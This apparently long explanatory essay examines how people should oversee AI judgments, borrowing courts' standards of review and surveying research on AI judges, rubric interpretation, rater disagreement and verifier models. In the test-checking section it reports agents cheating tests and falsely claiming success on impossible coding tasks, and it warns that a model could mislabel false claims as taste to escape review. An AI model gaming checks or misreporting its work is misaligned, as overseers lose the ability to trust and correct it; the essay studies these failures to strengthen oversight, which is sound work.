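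Consistency causes a different problem on matters of taste. Trial judges' decisions vary within the acceptable range, while one model may make the same choice every time. The AI judges disagreed over the dental answers, but a developer who trained a chatbot on only one AI judge's verdicts would push every user's answer in the same direction. *Democracy and Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that AI can entrench a majority's control at a minority's expense.

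### What a second look costs

An engineer can rerun a unit test with almost no effort, so the courts' concern about wasted effort barely applies to facts that a program can check, but it applies fully when a person has to read the file. The Superior Court of Los Angeles sends its staff as many as 30,000 requests a year for default judgments in debt cases, which are rulings for the creditor when the debtor hasn't responded. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, report that the court's attorneys spend about four minutes on each case, or 2,000 hours a year for 30,000 cases. The researchers' own assistants took 14.1 minutes per case, and at that rate the same cases would take about 7,000 hours.

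The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment after a quick review. They found defects that should have prevented judgment in 4% of the cases and inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount awarded in 10%.

AI reviewers could make a second look much cheaper. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) argues that they could examine every case, whereas people can examine only a sample, and that auditors could reuse tests across many systems. He accepts that his proposal fails if audit costs rise as fast as the systems' complexity, and he offers no measurements to show whether they do. Asking a model the same question repeatedly also has limits as a check. GPT-5-mini answered each of Xu and colleagues' questions 20 times, and its most common answer was wrong on 31% of them.

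### A partial inversion

US courts defer most on questions of fact and matters of discretion, and least on questions of law. Some of this order reverses for AI. An overseer has little reason to defer to an AI on a fact that an easy test can settle. On a matter of taste, the AI has no authority of its own, so an overseer has reason to defer to its choice only if someone entitled to choose has delegated the decision to it.

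The inversion is only partial because a hard-to-check claim puts the overseer in much the same position as an appeal judge, who knows less than the first decision-maker and can't easily learn more. Deferring to the AI on such a claim can make sense if it has a good record on similar ones. As in court, there is also little reason to defer on what a rule means. If a rubric rewards "helpful" answers, its author should decide whether an answer that only refers the user elsewhere counts.

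An overseer does not have to remake every choice just because the AI lacks authority. They may still leave decisions about tone alone to save labour, because changing them would achieve little.

### Deferring to the more accurate party

In *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025), the philosopher Benjamin Lange considers when people should believe an AI over their own judgment. He starts with systems that are demonstrably more reliable than their users in some field. One view, which he calls AI preemptionism, is that users should replace their own reasons with such a system's verdict. The argument is that if the system reliably outperforms its users, mixing in their own reasons will tend to make them less accurate.

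Suppose an AI gets 90% of 1,000 yes-or-no questions right, a person gets 70% right, and their errors are independent. They disagree on 340 questions, and the AI is right on 270 of those. If the person always defers, they get 900 right, but if they override the AI in a random half of the disagreements, they get 800. Overriding helps only if the person is right in more than half of the cases they override.

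Lange rejects preemptionism even so. Users may assume that an accurate system has already considered everything they know, and it may give no sign when it fails. A doctor who drops her own reasoning for an unexplained diagnosis has no basis left for questioning it. Lange proposes that users defer by default to a system with an established advantage, but withhold or revisit that deference if any of these conditions holds:

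- the question lies outside the field in which the system has been validated
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors
- a comparably reliable person or AI disagrees
- the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider

When none of these exceptions applies, Lange's user behaves as a preemptionist would, so the difference depends on whether people notice the exceptions. The last one is easy to abuse, because almost anyone who disagrees with a machine can think of something it might have missed. Lange concedes that few current systems will easily qualify, although some narrow medical-imaging tools come close. His argument is about what to believe, so it gives no reason to defer to an AI about which of two acceptable answers to prefer.

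### Deferring to a tested system

Courts usually review an agency's decision by examining its reasons and the record behind it. But an AI can give plausible reasons that had little to do with its output, so Caputo proposes "deference to audit", under which a court asks how well the agency tested the AI.

The agency would keep a dossier on the system's purpose, its data, its error rates for different groups, attempts to make it fail, and every later change. If independent auditors confirmed that the agency had followed the required audit procedures, the court would presume the technical parts of the decision were reasonable. A challenger could still win by identifying a specific flaw, such as a bias the tests missed. An update that materially changed outcomes would require a new notice and a revised dossier.

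This approach suits a system that makes thousands of similar judgments, because nobody has to review each one. But high overall accuracy can hide a serious failure. An audit of 1,000 claims could find 96% accuracy even if all 40 errors fell on a group of 50 people. The auditors would notice this only if they had thought to calculate that group's error rate separately.

The Regulatory Review objects more broadly that courts accept good procedure as a substitute for seeing inside an official's mind because government can't avoid using people, whereas it can avoid using AI. Officials also swear an oath and have whistleblower protections, and commercial vendors may keep a model's training data secret. These are good reasons to demand more from an audit, but they don't show that human judgment is easier to inspect. Caputo points out that officials' stated reasons may also be rationalisations,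 and auditors can run a model on thousands of test cases, far more than any official would agree to work through.

Auditing accuracy also doesn't settle whose values a system should apply. Caputo warns of "value laundering", in which a political choice passes for a technical result. He would require agencies to record how they make choices such as what error rates to tolerate, so that people could dispute them openly.

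### Reviewing everything afresh

Scott Schlegel, a Louisiana appeal court judge, argues in *Rethinking Appellate Review in the Age of AI-Assisted Judicial Decisions* that there are strong reasons to extend de novo review (review without deference) to every part of a decision that a trial judge reached with AI, including findings of fact. He sees no reason to defer to a bot when appeal judges can't see how it weighed the evidence or inspect its training data.

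Judges have already made mistakes with AI. ABA Journal's *How do judges use generative AI* reports that federal judges in Mississippi and New Jersey withdrew rulings containing errors such as made-up quotes, and that a Georgia appeal court overturned a divorce decree that relied on fake case law. But appeal courts can already correct a misstatement of the law without deferring to anyone, so Schlegel's proposal would mainly affect findings of fact and matters of discretion.

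In *Anderson v. City of Bessemer City, NC*, the trial judge had asked the winning side's lawyers to draft detailed findings. According to the summary in U.S. Supreme Court Reports, the findings still got deferential clear-error review because the judge had set the framework, the other side could respond, and the result was the judge's own considered conclusion. If a judge can adopt a draft from a lawyer who is paid to win, it is hard to see why a chatbot's draft should always lose deference. But a judge who signs a chatbot's findings without reading them has not reached a considered conclusion. Schlegel (2025), in *AI in Chambers*, tells judges to read the filings and settle the direction of their analysis before they use generative AI.

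Schlegel acknowledges that his proposal would add to appeal courts' work and could slow cases down. It could also encourage trial judges to hide their use of AI. And it treats a judge who used AI to find a document the same as one who used it to decide which witness to believe. Orbea and Froude sensibly suggest less scrutiny for the first use.

### Whether human reviewers catch AI mistakes

Fresh review by a person helps only if the person can improve on the AI's answer. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies that called for such oversight and concluded that most of the evidence was against them. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode algorithms that recommended releasing defendants before trial, which raised detention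 rates. Explanations of an algorithm's output sometimes made people trust it more even when it was wrong.

Green argued that requiring a human reviewer could make a bad system look safe and shift the blame for its errors to junior staff. He proposed that agencies show evidence that their form of oversight works before adopting an algorithm.

Later research partly supports him. *READY or Not* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Xu and colleagues showed people the AI's two most likely answers, with explanations, on questions where the AI was least confident. The participants' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. They improved by 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI got right, but by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points on those it got wrong.

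Worledge and colleagues found better results in a randomised trial with 66 law students, who checked debt cases against a list of legal requirements. For half the reviews, students had an AI assistant that recommended an answer on each requirement and cited the passages it relied on. With the assistant, students were 5.3 points more accurate and about 26% faster. They caught most of its mistakes but sometimes accepted an error that unaided students had avoided.

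Unaided students correctly judged whether a debt was too old to claim 78% of the time, compared with 87% for the assistant alone and 88% for students using it. The figures were 90%, 93% and 91% for judging whether the creditor had asked for more than the original complaint allowed, so students using the assistant would have done slightly better on that question by accepting every recommendation. Their small gains over the assistant alone were not statistically significant.

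The citations probably explain much of the difference between the two experiments. Checking a quoted date of last payment takes seconds, much less time than finding it in a 55-page file. Xu and colleagues' participants could read explanations but often couldn't test them quickly. Green's pessimism therefore seems right for many tasks, but less so where checking an answer is much easier than producing it. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most controlled studies use artificial tasks, so evidence from ordinary work remains thin.

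The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk systems to help human overseers stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that workplace conditions, which the provider doesn't control, also cause this bias. They add that the bias is hard to prove when nobody can establish the correct decision. On a matter of taste, an overseer who always agrees with the AI may be relying on it too much or may share its preferences.

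### What carries over from the courts

Courts match the depth of review to the question, and that practice applies to AI better than any particular level of deference does. Schlegel's suspicion of AI and Lange's respect for accuracy are each reasonable for some questions and misplaced for others. Overseers can also follow the Australian courts by deciding for themselves which answers are acceptable and then letting an AI choose among them.

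Appeals also depend on a separate reviewer. *Democracy and Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* calls for institutional separation between an AI system and whoever reviews it. A second copy of the same model provides little separation because it is likely to share the first copy's mistakes.

Appeal judges also need a record. For an AI, that means keeping the inputs, the instructions, the model version and a log of its steps, so that an overseer can review the judgment without relying on the model's own explanation.

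The clear-error standard can still apply to an AI's hard-to-check claims, but only if the AI has done well on the same kind of question. An appeal court presumes that a trial judge is competent, whereas an overseer should ask for test results, and test again whenever the developer changes the model.

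## Sorting a judgment into questions of fact, rule and taste

An overseer can match the depth of review to the question only after working out what the question is. Courts take mixed questions apart before they choose a standard of review. An overseer can do the same with a mixed judgment, such as the verdict that the dental referral is better, in four steps:

1. Split the verdict into parts that people could dispute separately.
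2. Settle what the instruction or rubric means, without deferring to the AI's reading, and record the answer for later cases.
3. Ask whether each remaining part has one right answer, and whether raters disagree less when they have more evidence and time.
4. Put each part into one of four classes: checkable fact, hard-to-check claim, meaning of a rule, or matter of taste.

A *checkable fact* is a matter of fact that an easy, reliable test can settle. The question of what the rule means comes first because raters who interpret it differently can seem to disagree about facts or values when they don't.

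### Splitting the verdict

The overseer lists what would have to be true, and what someone would have to prefer, for the verdict to hold. If the instruction was to choose the more helpful dental answer, the list might include:

- whether either answer warns against rinsing on the first day
- whether patients who follow the flossing answer have more bleeding or infection than patients who follow the referral
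- whether an answer that only refers the person elsewhere counts as help
- how much specific advice is worth giving up for extra caution

Verdicts about an agent's work need to be split up in the same way. Dubois and colleagues replace a broad question, such as why an agent failed a coding challenge, with narrower ones, such as whether the agent lacked a tool. They then look for a concrete signal in the log, such as the error message "command not found". But these signals can miss cases. When they searched their cybersecurity logs for words like "dangerous" and "sorry", they found some refusals but missed others that the models had phrased differently. Verdicts on open-ended research tasks are even harder to split up, because the goal itself may be vague.

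### What AI judges agree on when their verdicts differ

Splitting a judgment is worth the effort only if judges who disagree about the whole agree about some of the parts. Cao and colleagues, whose JudgeProfile study supplied the dental example, tested this on 50,013 pairs of answers from 17 public datasets. They had 21 AI judges pick the better answer in each pair and separately compare the two answers on each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, warmth and factual accuracy. Each judge made every attribute comparison twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and the main analysis counted only comparisons in which the judge picked the same answer both times.

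The main result excludes two small models that chose the second answer about 80% of the time. Pairs of the other 19 judges agreed on 91.9% of attribute comparisons when they chose the same winner and 85.9% when they chose different winners. Including the two small models lowers agreement between judges who chose different winners to 83.6%.

One pair of answers described home workouts. Of the 19 judges, 8 preferred answer A and 11 preferred answer B. All 19 found B more specific, and all 18 who judged insight consistently found A more insightful.

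Cao and colleagues model the step from attributes to verdict with the same $\sigma$ function that reward models use:

$$\Pr(\text{judge picks } A) \approx \sigma\big(b + w_1 d_1 + w_2 d_2 + \dots + w_{87} d_{87}\big)$$

Here $d_k$ is $+1$ if the judge finds more of attribute $k$ in answer A, $-1$ if it finds more in B, and 0 if it gives no consistent answer. The weight $w_k$ measures how much that attribute counts towards the judge's verdicts, and $b$ is a constant.

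For the workouts, insight is $+1$ and specificity is $-1$. A judge that gives insight a weight of 0.8 and specificity a weight of 0.3, and ignores everything else, picks A with probability $\sigma(0.5) \approx 0.62$. A judge with those two weights swapped picks A with probability 0.38, although the two judges agree on what the answers are like.

The real judges' weights stayed much the same when the researchers fitted them to different halves of the data, but they varied from judge to judge. Gemma 3 27B, for instance, gave more weight to empathy than to correctness. When two judges agreed on every attribute they could be compared on, with at least 20 such attributes, they still chose different winners in 14.5% of cases. Some of that disagreement may be noise, because each judge gave its overall verdict only once.

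Because the weights are separate from the attribute comparisons, people can change one without the other. Cao and colleagues kept each judge's comparisons and learned new weights from each dataset's labels, which came from human raters, AI raters or benchmark makers. On pairs held back for testing, average agreement with the labels rose from 66.48% to 71.97%, and all 21 judges improved. The average gain falls to about 4 percentage points without one dataset that has unusually clear differences in style.

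Reweighting moves a judge towards whatever the labels favour. Wordier answers tended to win in one dataset and lose in another, so someone still has to choose which labels to follow.

Average agreement is high, but agreement on questions of fact is much lower. When judges chose different winners, they agreed 91.5% of the time on which answer was more harmful, but only 64.2% of the time on which was more factually accurate and 66.0% on which had the more correct final answer. Coin tosses would agree 50% of the time. Some apparent disputes of taste are therefore disputes of fact, and an overseer who settled them by adjusting the weights would leave the factual error in place. Not all of this disagreement is worrying, because when both answers are accurate, a judge has little basis for calling one more accurate.

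The 85.9% figure also covers only the comparisons on which both judges were consistent, each choosing the same winner in both orders. Comparisons on which two judges chose different winners made up 22% of the total. Agreement falls to 69.5% if each judge's first answer counts, even when its second answer was different. An overseer should therefore treat an attribute as common ground only when several judges give the same answer in both orders.

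People showed a similar pattern in a much smaller test. On 21 disputed pairs, seven raters agreed with one another 57.6% of the time about the winner and 92.8% of the time about the attributes. The researchers chose these pairs to make the differences easy to inspect, so raters may agree less on ordinary pairs.

### Settling what the rule means

AI judges can agree on what an answer says and still disagree about whether it breaks a rule. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave three models OpenAI's full published specification for its models' behaviour and had them judge whether 5,000 answers complied. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of the answers as violations or unclear cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 36.5% and o3 flagged 35.5%. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.42, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect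 agreement. The researchers checked the disagreements and attributed most of them to different readings of the rules rather than oversights.

In one case, a parent wanted a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the answer listed other science topics but not those two. o3 passed the answer because it contained no scientific falsehoods. Claude 4 Sonnet failed it because it deliberately omitted two well-established theories. Both models described the answer correctly, but they disagreed about whether a duty to be accurate covers omissions. The people who write the specification have to decide which they want, because neither fact-checking nor a more capable judge can settle that question.

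The overseer should therefore decide the meaning of a rule afresh, or ask whoever has the authority to change it.

Leaving the question to the AI means accepting its default reading of the rule, which varies by model. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, adapted 56 rules from the principles that Anthropic wrote for Claude. They asked five open models whether the answers in 1,000 real conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. For a rule that answers must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", the figure was over 85%. All five models tended to read rules broadly, to a degree that depended on the model and the rule. Replacing one AI judge with another may therefore change what a rule means in practice, even if its wording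 stays the same.

A broad reading of a rule can have odd results. In a conversation that He and colleagues describe, GPT-4 played a robot operating a lift under Isaac Asimov's law against letting humans come to harm. After hearing that the city was locked down because of a virus, it shut a couple in the lift to keep them safe.

He and colleagues measure how much a rule divides its interpreters with entropy:

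$$D = -\sum_y P(y) \log_2 P(y)$$

where $P(y)$ is the share of interpreters who reach verdict $y$. If five judges agree, $D$ is 0. If they split four to one it is 0.72, and if they split three to two it is 0.97. The researchers tried two ways to reduce it. They rewrote rules until interpreters agreed more often, and they told judges how to read a rule, for example by its literal wording or by its purpose. Both made verdicts more consistent, although the best reading instruction depended on the rule.

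However, consistency alone can't determine what the instructions should say. Suppose five judges split three to two on whether a bare referral counts as help. Adding either "a referral counts as help" or "a referral does not count as help" to the instructions could bring $D$ down to 0. The overseer has to choose a meaning first, and can then use $D$ to check that the new wording conveys it.

Agreement also doesn't show that a rubric is safe to train on. *PReMISE* (2026), which presents a method for auditing and repairing rubrics, reports that judges using a rubric can agree closely even when it is easy to exploit. One of its repairs cut the rate at which adversarial answers fooled the judge from 46.4% to 36.0%, while agreement between judges hardly changed.

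The overseer should then write the ruling down. Courts follow precedent, and He and colleagues note that developers who train models on written principles have largely neglected such safeguards. A useful entry states the question, the answer, the reason for it and an example on each side of the line. For the dental case, the overseer might write that a referral alone counts as help when the person needs an examination, but not when general advice would answer the question. If 4% of 10,000 verdicts depend on this point, one ruling settles the rule for 400 of them. The overseer can add the ruling to the judges' instructions and run those cases again. If the judges still disagree on a case, their disagreement involves something besides the meaning of "help".

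Sometimes the right ruling is that the rule leaves a choice open. In another of Zhang and colleagues' cases, a user asked how to build tools for self-defence. OpenAI's models all refused to explain how to make a gun, but some suggested safer ways to stay protected and others offered nothing. All the answers passed the compliance check. The specification could include a rule that favours suggesting safer options. Without one, the choice between the two kinds of answer goes on to the next step.

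### Why raters disagree

After settling the rule, the overseer takes each remaining part and asks whether two people who knew all the relevant facts could disagree about it without either being mistaken. If they couldn't, the part is a matter of fact. Overseers often can't tell from the question alone, so it helps to find out why raters disagree. The raters may have made errors, the material may be ambiguous, or their values may differ. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a review of research on rater disagreement, adds that these causes interact. For example, an ambiguous sentence may mean one thing to one group of readers and something else to another.

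Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two collections in which several people had compared the same pairs of chatbot answers. Raters clearly diverged on 39% of the pairs in one collection, MultiPref, and on 24% in the other, HelpSteer2. The researchers read samples of these pairs and assigned causes, often more than one to a pair. Some of the causes were:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
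|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Layout, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A request open to more than one reading | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |

They conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than raters' mistakes. But nearly a quarter of the HelpSteer2 disagreements arose partly because raters missed errors in an answer or differed on how serious they were. An overseer who assumed that every disagreement was a matter of taste would overlook these errors.

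If people disagree because an item is ambiguous, clarifying it should reduce the disagreement. *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (2023) describes an experiment in which people judged how the meanings of two sentences were related. Their agreement on ambiguous sentences had a kappa of 0.12, which rose to 0.67 after the researchers rewrote the sentences to have a single meaning. Most of the raters could also see every reading of the original sentence, so their disagreement had not come from opposing views.

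Extra information helps most when raters lack it. In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) had people rate how toxic online comments were, and measured ambiguity (how unsure each rater was) separately from disagreement (how far raters differed). Adding context to the most ambiguous tenth of the comments reduced ambiguity by 25.7%. For the tenth with the most disagreement, guidelines from group discussion reduced disagreement by 11.2%. But adding context to every comment increased disagreement by 3.54%, perhaps because learning more about a comment made raters surer of opposing views.

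Carelessness is easier to rule out if raters show what they relied on. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines posts that some annotators had labelled hateful and others merely offensive, with each annotator highlighting the words behind their choice. The highlights overlapped about as much when annotators chose different labels (an average of 0.586 on a scale from 0 to 1) as when they chose the same one (0.568), and the difference was not statistically significant. Inattentive reading therefore probably doesn't explain the disagreements, but the overlap does not prove that the annotators had different values. With three annotators per post and no information about their backgrounds, the researchers couldn't distinguish cultural differences from personal ones.

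A majority vote can't make these distinctions either. *NUTMEG* (2025) points out that common methods for estimating annotators' competence treat the consensus as correct, so a minority group with a valid view of its own looks incompetent.

Collecting more ratings doesn't help much when raters disagree. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites research on judgments about sentence meaning in which disagreement persisted as researchers gathered more judgments. Extra ratings measure the split more precisely but give the raters no new information. The overseer should instead ask the same raters again, with more evidence and more time.

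Suppose 20 raters split 11 to 9 on whether the flossing answer is acceptable, and the overseer then gives them half an hour to read the clinical guidance on blood clots. If the vote becomes 18 to 2 against the answer, most of the original dispute was about facts. If all 20 accept the guidance and still split 11 to 9, their disagreement is more likely to be about how much risk a chatbot should take.

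This test can mislead in both directions. Raters may keep disagreeing about a fact because nobody has good evidence, as with how soon to resume normal brushing after an extraction. They may also converge on a matter of taste because one of them is persuasive or they are following a new guideline. The overseer should also ask each rater what would change their mind. A rater who says "a trial showing no extra bleeding" is disputing a fact, while one who would hold the same view whatever the trial showed is probably not disputing a fact.

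### Letting raters accept more than one answer

Rating forms often don't record the information needed for this step. Most use *forced choice*, which requires each rater to pick a single answer. The alternative is a *response set*, in which raters mark every answer they consider reasonable.

Suppose ten people judge whether a reply is too cautious, and they split five to five. If all ten would have accepted either answer, the reply is a borderline case and they don't disagree. If each would have accepted only their own answer, they disagree sharply. A forced choice gives the same result in both cases.

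Forced choice can also lead a developer to pick the wrong AI judge. A hypothetical clinic wants to flag every chatbot answer that a reasonable rater could call risky. It tests two AI judges on 100 answers, of which 60 are clearly fine, 10 are clearly risky and 30 are borderline. The clinic's raters would accept either label for the borderline answers, but would call them fine when forced to pick one.

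| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice on the 30 borderline answers | Risky | Fine |
| Response set on the 30 borderline answers | Risky or fine | Fine only |
| Clearly risky answers it recognises | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Agreement with the raters' forced choices | 70% | 98% |
| Answers it would flag, of the 40 the clinic wants | 40 | 8 |

Judge B scores much better on the usual test, but it would miss 32 of the 40 answers. Judge A differs from the raters on the borderline answers only in breaking ties the other way.

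*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) found that this happens with real AI judges. Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, the usual validation with forced choices selected judges that performed as much as 31% worse than those selected with response sets. That figure is the largest gap, and it depends partly on modelling, because the existing datasets recorded only forced choices and the researchers had to vary their assumptions about what else the raters would have accepted.

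An overseer can reduce the problem by telling raters how to handle borderline cases or by adding a "tie" option. Response sets take raters more effort, but the overseer can collect them on a small sample. When a rater marks two answers, the overseer still needs to ask why. The rater may think both are acceptable, not know which is true, or find the question unclear, and each reason suggests a different class.

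### Assigning the class

The overseer can now classify the parts of the dental verdict:

| Part of the verdict | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Neither answer warns against rinsing | Checkable fact | Anyone can read the two answers |
| Patients who follow the flossing answer have more complications | Hard-to-check claim | It is true or false, but finding out would take a clinical study |
| A bare referral counts as help | Meaning of a rule | Whoever is responsible for the instructions has to decide |
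| The extra caution is worth the lost detail | Matter of taste | People who agree on all the facts can still differ |

The overseer should revisit these classes when better tools or evidence appear. A clinical study comparing the two kinds of advice would move the second part into the first class, but no study could do that for the last part.

An overseer with little time should start by sorting the parts of a judgment that would reverse the verdict if the AI had them wrong. Parts that can't change the verdict can wait. For example, neither dental answer warns against rinsing, so the omission doesn't affect which is better, though it is a good reason not to send either to a patient.

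If part of a judgment seems to belong to two classes, it probably needs splitting again. For example, "This answer is too risky" combines an estimate of how often harm will occur with a view about how much harm is tolerable. If more splitting doesn't help, the overseer can provisionally treat the part as a hard-to-check claim, so that people at least keep looking for evidence.

### Who should do the sorting

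Overseers can sort kinds of questions rather than individual verdicts, which are too numerous to sort one by one. A rubric with 20 criteria needs 20 decisions, even if an AI judge applies it to a million answers. Some criteria will need splitting first, and unusual answers will raise new questions, so the overseer should also sort a sample of real verdicts from time to time.

The people who sort the questions need to know the subject, because a layperson may not realise that a medical question has an established answer. *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), an evaluation of AI on the records of patients with a blood cancer, offers a useful model. Two annotators answered each question independently. When they did not agree, a senior haematologist reviewed the same records along with both annotators' answers and evidence, and gave a final answer.

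The haematologist also classified the disagreements by cause. One category covered conflicting clinical conclusions, and another covered answers that were both correct but differed in detail. A third combined cases where the record was insufficient with cases where the question had more than one defensible reading. An overseer of AI should separate these two kinds of case, because missing evidence requires more investigation, whereas someone has to rule on how to read an unclear question.

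Even careful people sort the same judgment differently. *Diverging Preferences* reports a kappa of about 0.6 for agreement among three of its researchers, who independently assigned causes to the same 50 disputes from each collection. It makes sense to have two people sort each kind of question and a third resolve their differences. If two people who know the subject still can't agree on whether something is a matter of taste, the overseer should not assume that it is.

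An AI can help by proposing how to split a verdict into questions of fact, rule and taste, or by finding cases that two models interpret differently. But overseers should not defer to the AI on which kind of question they are facing. That classification determines how closely they check the answer, so an AI that could choose it would be setting its own standard of review.

A good test record is less reassuring about how an AI sorts questions than about its factual claims. If an AI labels a false claim as a matter of taste, nobody checks it, so the mistake never appears in the record. Training could make this worse if answers labelled as taste get lighter review, because a model rewarded for passing that review may learn to use the label more often.

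Current models' confidence also appears to be a poor guide to where people disagree. In their study of diverging preferences, Zhang and colleagues tested a reward model called Skywork on pairs of answers from MultiPref. When raters agreed on a winner, the model assigned an average probability of 84% to its preferred answer being better. When most raters called the pair a tie, the average was still 76%. An overseer who took high confidence as a sign that a question had one right answer would misclassify many of these ties. Skywork dates from 2024, and newer models may do better, but an overseer can find out only by comparing the models' labels with those of people who sorted the same questions independently.

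An overseer can safely act on an AI's label when it leads to closer review. If a model labels its own claim as a disputed fact that needs checking, an overseer who acts on that label loses only the time spent checking.

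## Checking claims that have a right answer

An overseer can settle one of the two matters of fact in the dental verdict by reading the answers. The other, whether patients who follow the flossing answer have more complications, is hard to check because checking costs money and may still give the wrong result. At some point the overseer has to decide whether to trust the AI instead.

### Tests, proofs and sources

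A reliable check can still miss what the overseer cares about. Suppose an agent writes a function that calculates how many days a customer has left to return a purchase, and the function passes all 20 unit tests. If every test uses a purchase and a return in the same month, the function may still give the wrong answer for a purchase made in late January and returned in February.

An agent that can edit the tests may make them pass without solving the problem. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites developers' own figures for impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. An overseer can guard against this by hiding some tests from the agent and running them on a clean copy of the code.

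Lean can check every step of a proof, but it can't confirm that the theorem is the one the overseer wanted. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Suppose the overseer wants a proof that two counts are always equal, and the agent writes this as "a − b = 0". Lean can accept a proof of that statement even if a is always 3 and b is always 5. Also, if a theorem's assumptions contradict each other, anything follows from them, so proving the theorem establishes nothing useful. The overseer can skip the proof, which may run to thousands of lines, but should read the theorem, its definitions and any axioms the agent added.

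Checking a source has a similar limit. An overseer can open the Oxford Health leaflet and confirm that a chatbot reported the leaflet's brushing advice correctly, but this doesn't show that the advice is right.

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) measured how well AI systems carry out checks like these. They planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, and ran 12 AI reviewing systems on the altered papers. Some errors were subtle, such as a slightly misquoted value, and others were blatant, such as percentages that add up to more than 100. The best system found 71% of the errors in astrophysics and 81% in machine learning.

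Tools helped when they supplied something the model lacked. Claude Code, an agent that can write and run calculations, found 91% of the numerical errors in the astrophysics papers, while the same underlying model with similar instructions but no tools found 79%. Citation errors were the hardest to find. The researchers' own system, Skepthical, which has to fetch and read the cited papers, caught 47% of them in astrophysics, and no other system caught more than 27%. Skepthical had no such lead in machine learning, apparently because the models had already learned that literature better.

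Planting errors also lets an overseer estimate how often a check catches mistakes. The estimate may be off, because planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than the ones an AI really makes. The overseer should also run the same check on clean copies to count false alarms. Most of the systems had false-alarm rates below 10%, and the false alarms came mainly from their objections to the mathematics.

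### A second model as verifier

If no program can check an answer, another model may help. One cheap method is to look at how probable the second model considers the first model's answer. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, define a score they call cross-model perplexity:

$$\text{CMP} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t\Big)$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the answer, and $p_t$ is the probability that the second model gives to token $t$ after the question and the earlier tokens. A two-token answer scores 1.1 if both probabilities are 0.9, and 10 if they are 0.5 and 0.02. In the paper's example, a Llama model answers that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942 (the right answer is 1941), and a Qwen model gives 1942 a low probability.

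Gorbett and Jana tested the score on small open models, with at most 8 billion parameters. They measured its quality by the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer scores higher than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the average was 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's uncertainty about its own answer. The second model helps most with confident errors, which the first model's own uncertainty can't reveal. But at 0.73, the right answer still scores higher than the wrong one in about a quarter of comparisons, so the score is better for choosing which answers to check than for deciding which are correct.

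Other ways of using the second model gave very different results. Asking it directly whether the answer was correct scored 0.52 on MMLU, barely better than chance. Having it solve the problem itself and comparing the two answers takes more computation, but scored 0.90 on school mathematics problems, against 0.62 for the low-compute method.

All of these methods depend on the second model not sharing the first one's mistakes. On a set of trivia questions, one pair of models with nearly equal accuracy scored 0.42, which is worse than guessing. But on MMLU, models of the same size from different families could check each other as well as a much stronger model could. At least for multiple-choice questions, an overseer choosing a verifier should probably look for a different developer before a larger model.

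A verifier's overall accuracy can make it look better than it is. Suppose an AI is right on 80% of claims, and a verifier accepts 95% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. The verifier judges 88% of claims correctly, even though it misses 40% of the errors. A verifier that accepted every claim would be 80% accurate.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways for an overseer to estimate a model's error rate. People can check a random sample of the model's answers, or a second model, the verifier, can judge a large number of them. The second option also needs people, who have to measure the verifier's own error rates and correct for them. On a hard multiple-choice test, the verifier reduced the number of human labels needed in only 6 of 56 model pairings, even before counting the cost of running it. When Claude Sonnet 5 checked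 GPT-5.5, it was right 84% of the time, but using it would have taken about four times as many human labels as checking a random sample. On a test that included images, no pairing saved any labels.

That result is about estimating an error rate, and a verifier that does this badly may still find individual mistakes worth correcting. To learn how many mistakes it misses, the overseer has to check answers it did not flag. Suppose a verifier flags 50 of 1,000 answers, and 40 of those are real errors. If the overseer checks a random 95 of the other 950 answers and finds 6 errors, the verifier probably missed about 60 and caught only 40% of all the errors. Dubois and colleagues recommend this kind of sampling for AI judges that scan agents' logs, and say that the people who label the sample should not see the judge's output beforehand.

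### People who check AI alerts

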